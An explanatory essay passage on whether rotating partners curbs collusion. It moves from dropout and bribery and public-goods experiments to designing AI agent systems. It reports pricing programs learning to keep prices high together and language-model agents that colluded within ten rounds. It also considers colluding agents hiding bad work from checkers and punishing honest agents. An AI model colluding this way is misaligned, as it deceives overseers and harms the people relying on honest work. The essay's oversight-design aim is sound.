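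In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compared dropout with both sexual reproduction and conspiracies. They suggested that ten conspiracies of five people would probably cause more havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. If each person is independently present in half of the draws, all fifty are present about once in a million billion draws. A particular group of five is complete once in 32 draws, and at least one of the ten groups is complete in 27% of draws.

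Small conspiracies are an improvement for a network because they still work when conditions change. Mixing is less promising for a designer who wants no conspiracies at all, because it is least effective against small groups and many selfish coalitions need only two members.

Dropout reduced one type of network's error rate on handwritten digits from 1.60% to 1.35%, but made training take two to three times as long. It mainly helps when a network would otherwise memorise its training examples. Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) found that language models trained with a single pass over the text performed better without dropout. Dropout still disrupted useful combinations of units, but there was little overfitting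 for it to prevent.

Similarly, agents trained to cooperate with one partner often fail with a new one. Arslan and colleagues note that random pairing during training does not fully solve this, because agents can still adapt too closely to the partners in their group. Training with more diverse partners helps. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained agents to play a cooperative cooking game with partners of varying skill. These agents worked better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves.

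This suggests that a designer could limit the harm reshuffling does to useful partnerships by first training agents to work with strangers. But the same training could also help agents collude with strangers. Pricing programs that could see their rivals' prices eventually learned to keep prices high even when their rivals kept changing, and agents already trained to work with strangers might learn this sooner.

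### Rotating public officials

Governments rotate officials for much the same reason as a designer might rotate agents. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version 2004) tested the policy in an experiment. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, an experimental currency, to offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers. An official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of the two players 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

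If a firm pays 6 talers and the official returns the favour, both end the round with 48. If the official instead takes the bribe and decides honestly, the official ends with 54 and the firm with 28. In a single round, the official therefore has no reason to return the favour, and the firm has no reason to pay. When the same two meet repeatedly, they can sustain the exchange because the firm can stop paying after being cheated.

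Abbink had 54 participants change partners at random every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Increase in the next bribe after a favourable decision, compared with an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
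| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Firms offered less, and officials were less likely to return the favour when bribed. The rotating participants were in groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official in about a third of rounds, but participants did not know this and could not recognise each other. Rotation within a small pool may therefore work if partners remain anonymous, although identities are harder to hide in a real office. The comparison is also weaker because Abbink did not assign people at random to fixed or changing pairs.

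Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more consistently than its effect on firms. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were more likely to keep a stranger's bribe without returning the favour. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

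An official can keep a bribe and still decide honestly, so bribery depends on trust between the official and the briber. If both sides gain from breaking a rule whatever the other does, as Cahyono's agents did, rotation gives neither a new reason to stop.

### Cooperation that benefits the group

Public-goods experiments show how rotation might affect useful cooperation. In a typical design, four people each receive some money and decide how much of it to invest in a common project. Every unit invested pays each person 0.4 units. The group gains 1.6 units, but the investor gets back only 0.4, so each person earns most by investing nothing. In the "partners" version, groups stay together, and in the "strangers" version, the experimenter forms new groups every round.

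Abbink's review of the experiments to 1999 found no consistent answer.

| Experiment | Who contributed more |
|---|---|
| Andreoni (1988) | Strangers |
| Weimann (1994) | No significant difference |
| Burlando and Hey (1997) | Partners, in one of two groups of participants |
| Palfrey and Prisbey | Mainly more erratic behaviour among strangers |
| Croson (1996) | Partners |
| Keser and van Winden | Partners |
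| Fehr and Gächter (1998) | Partners |

Andreoni's result is the weakest evidence of the seven because all his strangers interacted with each other, so they provided only one independent observation. The other six suggest that mixing often, but not always, reduces useful cooperation.

In the published version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment (2000), partners invested about 38% of their money and strangers about 19%. When participants could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions, the figures rose to about 85% and 58%, so strangers with this power cooperated more than partners without it. A designer who reshuffles agents might preserve some useful cooperation by letting them see and penalise poor work. But colluding agents could use the same power to punish honest ones, so the designer would need to control how agents use it.

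### Skill, trust and accountability

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals. Surgeons who had recently performed more operations at a hospital had better results there, but not at the other hospitals where they worked. Part of their skill apparently depended on familiar colleagues, equipment or routines, so they could not take it with them to another hospital.

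Abbink lists similar drawbacks of rotating officials. Officials need time to learn each new job and broader training to cover several, which may mean paying them higher salaries. His experiment included none of these drawbacks, because every round presented the same simple choice.

Rotation can also weaken rewards for good work. It prevented the firms in the experiment from rewarding a particular official for a corrupt favour, but it also prevents clients from rewarding an official for careful, honest service if they never meet again or cannot recognise each other. Frequent changes may also make AI agents' faults harder to trace, because several agents may have worked on the same task before anyone discovers the fault. A permanent record of each agent's work would help with both problems, provided the people who run the system can read it and colluding agents cannot use it to find each other.

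Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. Overly broad penalties could make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. Random mixing treats every partnership alike, so no one has to decide which ones are collusive. This is useful when collusion is hard to detect, but it also breaks up honest partnerships.

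### When the gain exceeds the loss

In Abbink's experiment, rotation raised average earnings by 2.63 talers, or about 9%. A real office with the same level of corruption would benefit if retraining and lost experience cost less than this gain. If harmful decisions were a tenth as common and rotation prevented the same proportion of them, the gain would be about 0.9%, and even a small loss of skill would cancel it. Rotation therefore makes most sense in jobs where collusion is likely and harmful, such as customs inspection, and where a newcomer can soon work as well as an experienced colleague.

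The loss from mixing also depends on how often the designer changes teams. Suppose that new teammates start 20% below their full productivity and improve steadily to reach it after 20 rounds. They lose nearly 20% of their output if teams change every round, but only about 1% on average if teams change every 200 rounds. In Arslan and colleagues' simulated market, changing partners about every 200 rounds lowered profits as much as changing them every 50. Mixing can therefore curb collusion with little loss of output if agents learn to work well together much faster than they learn to collude.

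The order could also be reversed. Cahyono selected pairs of language-model agents that had begun to collude within ten rounds, so changing partners every 200 rounds would have come far too late for them. Neither Cahyono nor Arslan and colleagues measured how much useful work agents lose when their partners change, so designers would have to measure both speeds for their own agents and tasks.

A designer can also mix more selectively than recombination can. Two agents that program a complicated project together might stay paired while the agent that checks their work changes every time. This keeps much of the useful familiarity but breaks up the partnership between programmers and checker, which is the one most likely to hide bad work. The new checker would lack experience of the project, but it could read the code and test results without adopting the previous checker's conclusions. If good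 checking depends on long experience, the designer would have to choose between an experienced checker and a new one, or use both.
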